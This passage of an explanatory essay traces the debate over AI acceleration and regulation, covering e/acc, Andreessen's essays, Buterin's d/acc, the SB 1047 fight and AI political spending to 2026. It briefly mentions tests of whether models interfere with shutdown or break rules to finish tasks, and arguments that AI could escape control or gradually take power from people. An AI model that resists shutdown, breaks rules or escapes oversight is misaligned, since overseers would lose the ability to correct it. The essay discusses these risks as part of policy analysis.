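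The physics supports less than this. Jezos and bayeslord cite a result of Jarzynski and Crooks, which says that a process that produces entropy S, in units of Boltzmann's constant, is e^S times as likely as the same process running backwards. For S = 10 that is about 22,000 times, which helps explain why eggs don't unscramble. But the result doesn't imply that when two different processes are possible, the one that produces more entropy will happen. Forests still exist, even though a wildfire turns a forest's stored energy into heat far faster than the living forest does.

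Jezos and bayeslord also appeal to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of all firms grow by 10 percent a year and half don't grow at all. Average growth is 5 percent, and a year later it is 5.2 percent, because the faster firms are now a larger share of the economy. If half grow by 20 percent and half shrink by 10 percent, the average again starts at 5 percent but rises to 7.1 percent. From the theorem, they conclude that regulation slows progress by making everyone more alike.

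That is a reasonable case for letting firms try different things, so long as a firm that fails harms mainly itself. It doesn't hold if one failed experiment can destroy every other firm too, because there would be no firms left to select from. People who fear superintelligence think AI may be that kind of experiment.

They also argue, without relying on physics, that regulators use simple models of a complicated society, that information decays on its way up to them, and that a corrupt official at the top can spoil everything below. The economist Friedrich Hayek said similar things about central planning. This is a good reason to be wary of detailed rules for a technology nobody understands yet, but also a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that unregulated development will turn out well.

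Even if all the physics were right, it would describe only what tends to happen. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. According to a commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, some supporters answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That might be a reason to give up, but it doesn't make the outcome good, and if growth will win anyway, nobody needs to campaign for it.

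The argument needs a premise about what is valuable, and a plausible one is that more life and intelligence is good. Growth is then good only as long as it produces them. A commenter in *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* accused the movement of forgetting this. He said its members adopt a proxy for what they care about, forget that it is a proxy, and choose the proxy when the two conflict. He suspected that a committed member would agree, but would say that humanity went wrong first, by wanting love and friendship when the universe's goal was entropy.

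### Humans and their successors

The thermodynamic argument doesn't require humans to stay in charge, and Jezos and bayeslord don't claim that it does. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They find it "awfully anthropocentric" to insist that the future belong to enhanced humans, and expect people to see that idea one day as we now see the belief that the sun goes around the earth. They add that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared the species that branched off from it.

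This is close to the opposite of the empowerment view. The comparison with evolution isn't comforting either, because most species that gave rise to new ones are extinct.

They do care whether the successors are conscious, but they say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without experiencing anything, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, the process they want to speed up could end in a universe with no conscious beings to benefit from it. A defender in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the real disagreement was about whether markets automatically keep AI in line with what people want. Markets do serve people who can pay, but it is less clear whether they would keep serving people if machines earned most of the money.

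### Andreessen's argument for AI

The essay that brought accelerationism to a large audience barely mentioned any of this. On June 6, 2023, Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, took almost 7,000 words to answer what he considered a panic. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. His case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

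1. Intelligence improves almost every outcome in life.
2. AI will give everyone more intelligence to use.
3. AI is code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will not decide to kill anybody.
4. The other dangers are either imaginary or manageable.
5. Developing and spreading AI is therefore a moral obligation.

The first premise makes the benefits look large. Andreessen cites studies in which smarter people do better at school, at work and in health, and he credits intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Some of the individual advantage is relative, since a company has only one chief executive however clever its staff become. The historical evidence is better, because a new medicine can help everyone. In his annotated copy of the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objected that Andreessen's list of what intelligence has built leaves out weapons.

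The second premise is that machine intelligence will benefit people. Andreessen promises every child a tutor and every scientist a collaborator, and expects even wars to kill fewer people, because commanders will have better advice. Jacobs replied that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people. Better advice helps people achieve their goals, including terrible ones.

Andreessen accepts this in part. Of the five dangers he considers, he thinks only misuse by bad people is real, and he would deal with it through existing criminal law and defensive AI. He says every proposed bad use he knows of is already illegal. But the law can't do much about an attack that kills the people who would have enforced it, so his approach depends mostly on the defensive systems being ready first.

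Andreessen's argument depends most on the third premise, because without it the benefits would have to be weighed against a risk of losing everything. He says that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will", and repeats the argument from evolution that LeCun and Zador made in 2019. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, criticized his sentence about AI having no goals for containing so many questionable assumptions. *Why AI may not save the World*, whose author shares Andreessen's enthusiasm, objects that nobody can currently rule out AI developing its own goals.

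Both replies could have gone further, since the premise fails even if AI never wants anything. A heat-seeking missile isn't alive and has no desires, but it follows the aircraft when the pilot turns. Safety depends on whether a system keeps adjusting its actions to bring about some result. Jacobs noticed that Andreessen calls AI tutors infinitely patient and compassionate, then dismisses the idea that code could be hostile. Andreessen could reply that a program can act patiently without feeling anything, but the same is true of acting dangerously.

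He also asked what evidence would prove the fear wrong, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. In 2023 his opponents had few good answers. Tests of whether models interfere with shutdown or break rules to finish a task now provide partial answers. He didn't propose a test of his own claim that AI will never pursue a goal against people, which needs the same kind of evidence.

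### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen divided the people who want AI regulated into two groups, borrowing an economists' story about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was destroying society. Bootleggers profited from it because it shut down their legal competitors. With AI, he said, the Baptists truly believe it may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

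Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted in order to rein in the large American banks. Those banks grew much larger after it passed. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to the harm of smaller rivals. He therefore thinks that large companies, start-ups and open-source developers should all build as fast as they can, with no protection for any of them, and that the United States should make sure it beats China.

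The theory is useful, but it also applies to opponents of regulation. Companies that would lose money under a rule have as much reason to oppose it as those who would profit have to support it, and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen never examines his own motives. Andreessen also stretched the term "bootlegger" to cover most of his critics, writing that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably one. By that standard, a doctor paid by a hospital to warn people about smoking would also be a bootlegger. Andreessen did concede that questioning motives isn't enough and that the Baptists may sometimes be right.

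### The Munk Debate

Sixteen days after Andreessen's essay, LeCun argued a similar position in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. He and Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, supported it.

Bengio and Tegmark argued that machines smarter than people might be only years or a few decades away, and that nobody knew how to control them. Such machines could do enormous harm if malicious people used them or if they pursued badly chosen goals. To make their case, Bengio and Tegmark had to show only that the chance of a catastrophe was too large to ignore, not that one was likely.

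LeCun answered that existing systems were far from human intelligence, and that engineers would build later ones to be controllable. Mitchell called the danger speculative and said that focusing on it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. She also doubted that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant by the goals they gave it. But a machine could understand exactly what people meant and have no reason to do it, just as a good tax lawyer can know what the legislature intended and still use a loophole.

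| Audience vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

The side that gains the most votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although almost two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. A three-point swing means that a net 30 of every 1,000 voters changed sides, and it might mean even less if some people voted only once. If the two votes came from separate groups of 1,000 people, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points about one time in six. The audience had also chosen to attend a debate on AI, so it wasn't a sample of the public.

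The wording was also a problem. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1 percent might vote differently because only one of them considers that an existential threat, so the results didn't show whether people disagreed about the risk or about the wording. Even a much larger swing would have shown only that one pair was more persuasive that evening.

### The October manifesto

Andreessen's next essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 16, 2023), endorsed accelerationism by name and extended the argument from AI to all technology. It is written as a creed, and many of its paragraphs begin "We believe". Andreessen said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for those ideas.

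Andreessen's manifesto combined e/acc with the view that AI only empowers people. Its list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord, and also includes Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to help people understand complex problems. Andreessen borrowed the "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, the philosopher behind an older and darker accelerationism, but insisted that it serves humans: "All the machines work for us." He didn't mention that Jezos and bayeslord were content for machines to succeed humans.

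The manifesto also claimed that slowing AI kills people, which the June essay had not done. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen wrote, and he called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". AI may well prevent many deaths, including from disease and car crashes, and people who campaign for delay should be willing to count them.

But those deaths have to be weighed against the lives a delay might save. Suppose a year's delay would lead to 5 million deaths, and the world has 8 billion people. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 5 million divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 1,600. If the chance of everyone dying is zero, as Andreessen thinks, or if delay does nothing to reduce it, the delay leads to 5 million deaths and prevents none. The charge of murder therefore depends on the premise that code has no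 goals, and anyone who thinks there is even a small chance the premise is wrong has to ask how much a delay would reduce the risk.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the most constructive reply in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade of delay is very damaging. He also thought American regulators were much too slow to approve drugs. But he denied that a "techno-capital machine" makes progress automatic. Air pollution fell and the ozone layer began to recover because people decided to fix them, through measures such as the Montreal Protocol.

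Buterin regarded AI as a new kind of mind that might overtake ours, and he doubted that people could keep control of it. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and he thought that in a long conversation they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

LeCun could object that the slave in this story wants to be free, and that engineers need not build a machine that does. Buterin had another argument that doesn't depend on machines wanting freedom. If machines decide better and faster than people, countries and companies that let machines decide will beat those that insist on human control. Even if every machine were obedient, people could lose power by handing it over one decision at a time. He concluded that humans in a world run by superintelligence would probably be pets, however kind the machines were.

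His alternative was "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He argued that developers should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples were air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing who they are. He compared the result to Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay free without a powerful central ruler.

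He wanted decentralization because he feared concentrated power almost as much as he feared AI. In nine small polls on social media, he asked whether people would prefer one organization to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or a ten-year delay for everyone. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, whichever organization he named. His followers aren't typical of the public, but the result counts against the assumption that people who distrust authority always favor acceleration.

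AI is harder to classify as defensive or offensive than air filters are, because a program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether attacker or defender. Buterin admitted that d/acc left the problem of superintelligence unsolved. His tentative answer was for humans to merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading their minds. Merging would keep people involved in decisions, but nobody knows whether it is possible, and AI seems likely to advance much faster than brain-computer interfaces.

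The essay won praise both from people who wanted to speed AI up and from people who feared it, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism. It may have appealed partly because it gave engineers something to build. Buterin thought that AI safety campaigners mostly told developers to stop, and that e/acc supporters told them they were already heroes.

### The movement by 2026

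By late 2023 people were adding "e/acc" or rival labels to their names on Twitter. One user quoted by Studio Dirt called the labels "pronouns for tech people". The fashion has since faded, but the founders and their allies have kept working. Verdon runs Extropic, which is developing chips that use random thermal noise to do AI calculations. Andreessen was still describing AI as code in August 2025, when he discussed the thermodynamic roots of e/acc in Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. His firm also became a large political spender.

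Buterin moved further from both men. In January 2025 he proposed making the developers and users of AI legally liable for harm, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). He also proposed building into computer hardware the ability to impose a worldwide "soft pause", which could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. By the reasoning in Andreessen's manifesto, imposing such a pause would be a form of murder.

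In March 2026 Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast run by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm (*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026). They discussed thermodynamics, open-source hardware and whether anyone should slow AI down.

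## The fight over AI laws, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, less than a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, his firm sent President Biden an open letter defending open-source AI. The signers were Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. Biden had just issued an executive order on AI. Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture."

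### The claim that AI was no longer a black box

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them, so people often call AI a black box. In its letter to Biden, Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that safety advocates raise this problem, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm said the same to a House of Lords committee, and one of its partners, Martin Casado, repeated it at a US Senate forum.

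If that were true, outsiders could search an open-weight model for dangerous abilities before anyone used it, and regulators would have less to worry about. If it is not, publishing a model gives everyone access to all its abilities, including any its makers missed.

Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. His reply appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their views are about as far from Andreessen's as anyone's in this debate, but two people on his side also conceded that the statement was false. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter, and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue."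 Casado admitted it when pressed. Yudkowsky and Soares know of nobody who has corrected the record with either government.

They also describe an example of good work in the field from a year later. Language models of the time often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined a small model and found that some of the parts most active during this answer were associated with dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. The result was impressive, but it took skilled people and specially built tools to explain one wrong answer to a simple arithmetic question.

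The firm may have misread a real advance, since Anthropic had identified some understandable features in a very small model that October. LeCun's signature is harder to explain, because he knows how neural networks work. But people often sign open letters because they agree with the main point, and he didn't need the claim, since his own case for safe AI depends on designing the right objectives. The firm's other arguments to the Lords were at least debatable. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, Andreessen Horowitz said that academics can't afford to train such models and need open ones, and that heavy regulation would help China.

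### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a California bill, SB 1047, to prevent catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The final text, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. Wiener said in July that no publicly released model had yet used that much computation. A company that modified another developer's covered model had duties under the bill only if it spent more than $10 million doing so.

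SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. The developer also had to take reasonable care that the model would not cause or materially enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains. Companies could decide the details of their own plans. The bill did not require a license or ban models above any size.

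Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes the campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organized a letter from founders. Wiener (2024) replied to both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered him on August 2 with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. Some claims in this exchange were false, and others were predictions or arguable readings of the law.

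| Claim | How it compares with the bill |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse (Y Combinator) | False. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, and amendments in August removed the perjury clause |
| Developers must prove that their models can't possibly be used for dangerous purposes (Andreessen Horowitz) | False. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance", and later for "reasonable care" |
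| Developers must be able to shut down open models that others have downloaded (Andreessen Horowitz) | False of the final text. The duty covered only copies that the developer controlled |
| The bill would burden start-ups (Andreessen Horowitz) | True only of the few that could spend the sums above. The $10 million floor for modified models came after the firm's letter |
| Companies could escape by leaving California (both firms) | Disputed. Wiener said that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that courts presume state laws stop at the border and that the text did not say otherwise |
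| The bill would "essentially kill open source AI" (LeCun) | A prediction, which nobody could test after the veto |

Lovely's *Lies and deception* traces how some of these claims spread. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI scientist at Stanford, wrote that the shutdown rule would devastate the open-source community, without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then cited Li when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi. Lovely calls Andreessen Horowitz's claims lies but also names critics of the bill who argued in good faith.

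Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source software or models, told Wiener that they supported his goals but feared for the open-source community. Their fear was plausible because many start-ups can't afford to train a large model, so they build on free ones from companies like Meta. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports the worry that liability would make Meta stop releasing them, which would deprive start-ups of their main tool even if the law exempted them completely.

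LeCun shared an article by Andrew Ng opposing the bill and added the prediction quoted in the table (Fortune, 2024). That September, Geoffrey Hinton endorsed a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do, and he blamed inexperience, naivety and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

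If he was right that dangerous abilities were far off, the bill would have done little good for some years. But it would have been fairly easy to obey, because a model that couldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe should pass the tests. His objection is stronger if a developer couldn't show that a safe model was safe. Meta made a similar argument. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that the company complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and said that nobody had benchmarks for the tests the bill required.

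Anthropic (2024) agreed that the science was immature but concluded that, because best practice was still changing, the law should require each company to write a plan and be honest about it. Companies would be liable if a bad plan led to disaster. After getting about half of the many amendments it had asked for, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It was not certain of this, and it still objected to the bill's audit rules and to the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred.

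OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day without playing down the danger. It argued that Congress should regulate biological and nuclear risks because they are matters of national security, and that states should deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener said that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to putting state agencies in charge of national security risks. Anthropic had already addressed OpenAI's argument, writing that federal rules might be better in theory but Congress probably wouldn't act in time.

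### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it for something risky, such as making critical decisions.

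Newsom objected that the bill covered too few small developers, the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's earlier complaint that it would cover too many. He mentioned the harm to innovation, but he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The companies that fought the bill got the result they wanted, but Newsom's stated reasons give little support to the idea that AI is harmless.

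Newsom then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to study the most advanced models. California State Senate records show that Wiener drew on the group's work for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Washington against the states

Vice President JD Vance argued for the empowerment view at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said, sensibly, that when a huge company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He promised that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings, but that promise was about jobs and gives no reason to think that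 people could control a machine more capable than they are.

In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that part. In December Trump issued an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for the state laws. In October 2025 he wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups. The next month he warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). The warning may have been correct, but it did not depend on whether AI was safe. Weigel also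 quotes Michael Toscano, a conservative critic, who said that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented the technology industry.

In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework under which federal law would override state AI laws. The Common Dreams article *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money* reports that a nonprofit called Build American AI urged Congress to adopt it. Large AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September, but Congress had not adopted the framework by the November elections.

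### The political funds

Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The network began in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose own fund had spent heavily in 2024. Its known donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one light federal law instead of many state laws. Meta planned to put another $65 million into state elections through its own political funds, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

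On the other side, two former members of Congress founded Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic is its largest known donor, and several of Anthropic's early investors were prominent supporters of effective altruism. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that millions more came from donors whose names are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the total came from effective altruists. Leading the Future can also hide donors through its nonprofit.

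Effective altruist money had also helped the supporters of SB 1047. Dan Hendrycks advised on the bill, and the political arm of his Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The center had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Fortune (2024) covered that connection during the fight.

Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

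| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future raised more than Public First but spent less. Its candidates won more often, but that is weak evidence of influence because many of them ran in safe seats. The race of Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, is a better test because the two networks opposed each other in it. At first the attacks seemed to help him by making him better known, but he lost in June, even though Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival. The result also hurt the winning side, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a plan to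 give another $25 million.

Neither side talked much about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) described a Leading the Future advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. An advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her, and neither advertisement told voters anything about superintelligence.

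Both networks also spent mostly in the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. But Leading the Future and a closely linked fund spent $4.8 million on one such race, supporting the Republican Darline Graham for Senate in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

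Public First helped Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law, win seats in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Its spokesman pointed out, however, that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a group that wants little regulation has to persuade only 41 senators.

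### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Regulation can protect large companies because many of its costs are fixed. If obeying a law costs $2 million a year, that takes 0.2 percent of a company's $1 billion budget but 20 percent of a rival's $10 million budget, and the rival may go out of business. One can judge whether an AI law would favor large companies by looking at whom it binds, whom it exempts and which companies fought it.

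SB 1047 does not fit the charge well. It would have bound the companies with the most money and exempted almost everyone else. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Meta, opposed the bill that would supposedly have benefited them. A company just below the $100 million threshold might have hesitated to cross it, and start-ups could have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing models, but these would have been side effects. SB 53 also places its main duties on large developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers making less than $500 million have to publish only a less demanding report.

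Anthropic's position deserves more suspicion than the exemptions suggest. It told Newsom that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans like those in SB 1047, and that some companies still didn't. A law requiring such plans would burden those companies more than Anthropic, so Anthropic could gain from it while sincerely believing in it. But the competitors it would burden are other very large companies, so this doesn't support Sacks's claim about damage to start-ups.

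The test also applies to the campaign against state laws. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, argues for regulating harmful uses of AI rather than its development, partly to protect start-ups. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI developers in 2024, and many of them would save money by following one law instead of fifty. But the firm also holds a large stake in OpenAI. Cancelling laws like SB 53 would help the largest developers most, because those laws impose the most requirements on them.

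The dispute over open models is closer to what Andreessen had in mind. In July 2026 his firm joined Hugging Face, IBM and others in signing Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that opposes sweeping restrictions on open-weight AI. A ban on such models would remove competitors of the companies that sell closed ones, and it would help Anthropic and OpenAI more than an audit requirement would. A company that demanded a ban on safety grounds would therefore need to produce very good evidence.

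### Baum's conditions in 2026

In 2018, Baum drew up a checklist of conditions for politicized skepticism, or doubt with an ulterior purpose. Many more of those conditions hold now than did then, though some apply to both sides.

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is profitable, and proposed rules threaten the profits | Mostly met. AI drives much of the US stock market, and SB 1047 allowed penalties of 10 to 30 percent of a model's computing cost |
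| The people in charge oppose regulation on principle | Divided. Andreessen mostly does, OpenAI asks for federal rules, and Anthropic wants stricter ones |
| Companies pay to spread doubt | Partly met. They spend heavily on politics, but their advertisements seldom discuss AI's dangers |
| Skeptics address officials and the public more than researchers | Met by the 2023 letters. LeCun addresses both |
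| Skeptics attack opponents' character and do not apologize | Met in part, and some of their opponents do the same |
| A company's public doubts contradict its own researchers | Not shown |
| The experts best placed to judge also build the technology | Still met |
| The evidence stays inconclusive | Still met for superintelligence |
| The companies control channels of information | Still met |

The most damaging case would be a company contradicting its own researchers, and the fight over SB 1047 came closest to that. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter that Hinton endorsed, which warned of "severe risks". OpenAI disagreed with its employees about which government should deal with those risks, but it had not denied that they existed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill, but he was repeating in public what he had told other researchers since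 2019. Meta benefited from his opinion, but that doesn't mean he held it for Meta's sake.

The statement that AI was no longer a black box is a much better example of what Baum described. A firm with a financial interest told two governments that a scientific problem was solved, specialists told the firm it was wrong, and one of its partners admitted the mistake. According to Lovely, Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months later. Even so, carelessness would explain most of this, as it did for Carmack. Internal documents eventually showed what tobacco and oil companies had privately believed, but no similar documents have emerged from the fight over AI laws.

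## Two opposite claims about marketing, and the business models behind them

Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of marketing. Some think companies promise that AI will empower everyone because nobody could sell an assistant while saying that it might turn on its owner. Others think companies warn that AI could end the world because the warning makes the technology sound impressive.

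### Selling a loyal assistant

Mark Zuckerberg promised empowerment in *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter from Meta dated July 30, 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that everyone would have one that "helps you achieve your goals". He contrasted Meta with unnamed companies that wanted to automate all valuable work and let humanity "live on a dole of its output". He expected people to use their superintelligence mainly through devices such as glasses that see what they see and hear what they hear, a product Meta already sold.

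That November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described it as "explicitly designed only to serve humanity" and promised a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one. Elsewhere on Microsoft's site, he called it AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it." But according to a Fortune headline, he also predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. The headline may exaggerate, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

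Companies have an obvious commercial reason to make such promises. People won't give their bank details and medical records to an agent they expect to betray them. Zuckerberg more or less acknowledged this in *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's much longer letter of August 2026. A company that sells agents would therefore call them loyal whether or not they were. The software consultant Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the letter "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy."

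Neither man simply reassures his readers, though. Suleyman asks how anyone will control a system that keeps getting smarter than people, and writes that nobody he has met "has a reassuring answer to this question," an unusual admission from someone selling AI. In the same essay he promises AI that "won't, that can't open a Pandora's Box". He can write both because he defines humanist superintelligence as AI that always serves people, so a system that escaped wouldn't count. The promise rests mostly on that definition, although he also suggests limiting each system's autonomy and keeping it to a particular field, such as medicine.

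Zuckerberg offers more of an argument. People want incompatible things, so he thinks no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, and that safety has to come from giving everyone their own. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. PPC Land, a trade publication about digital advertising, pointed out that he skips the case where access is broad but unequal. Meta itself plans a free version for everyone and an auction for people who want more computing power.

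He also argues that once billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests", meaning that the agents will pursue what their users want. But wide use shows that people trust a product, or at least put up with it, not that it serves their interests. Well over a billion people used Facebook while its software was maximizing clicks, an objective the company later dropped.

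One of Zuckerberg's own figures also weakens his case for a balance of power. He writes that an AI system that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. Suppose one system does this and nobody else has its improvements. If it runs on a share s of the world's computing power, it matches everyone else combined when

100s = 1 − s

which gives s = 1/101, or about 1 percent. Zuckerberg sees the danger, and his remedy is for companies to devote a large majority of their computing power to people's goals. In this example even 99 percent would be slightly too little. The remedy works only if improvements spread quickly, as he says they usually do, or if several companies reach this point together.

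### Selling a terrifying machine

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a related complaint about criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into fears, which he called "criti-hype". Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, applies the term to criticism of software that cannot do what its makers claim. The company Faception, for example, says it can predict from a picture of someone's face whether they are a terrorist. A critic who warns that this would give governments frightening powers concedes that the software works, and Sharma would rather critics argued that it doesn't.

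Vinsel complained about critics. In *Afraid of AI?*, a Los Angeles Times column from March 2023, Brian Merchant made a similar complaint about the companies. Sam Altman had just said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology OpenAI was selling. Merchant wrote that a chief executive would keep saying such things because doomsaying "serves your marketing strategy." He argued that it makes people curious to try the product and, more importantly, frightens managers into buying it before their competitors do. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that this fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

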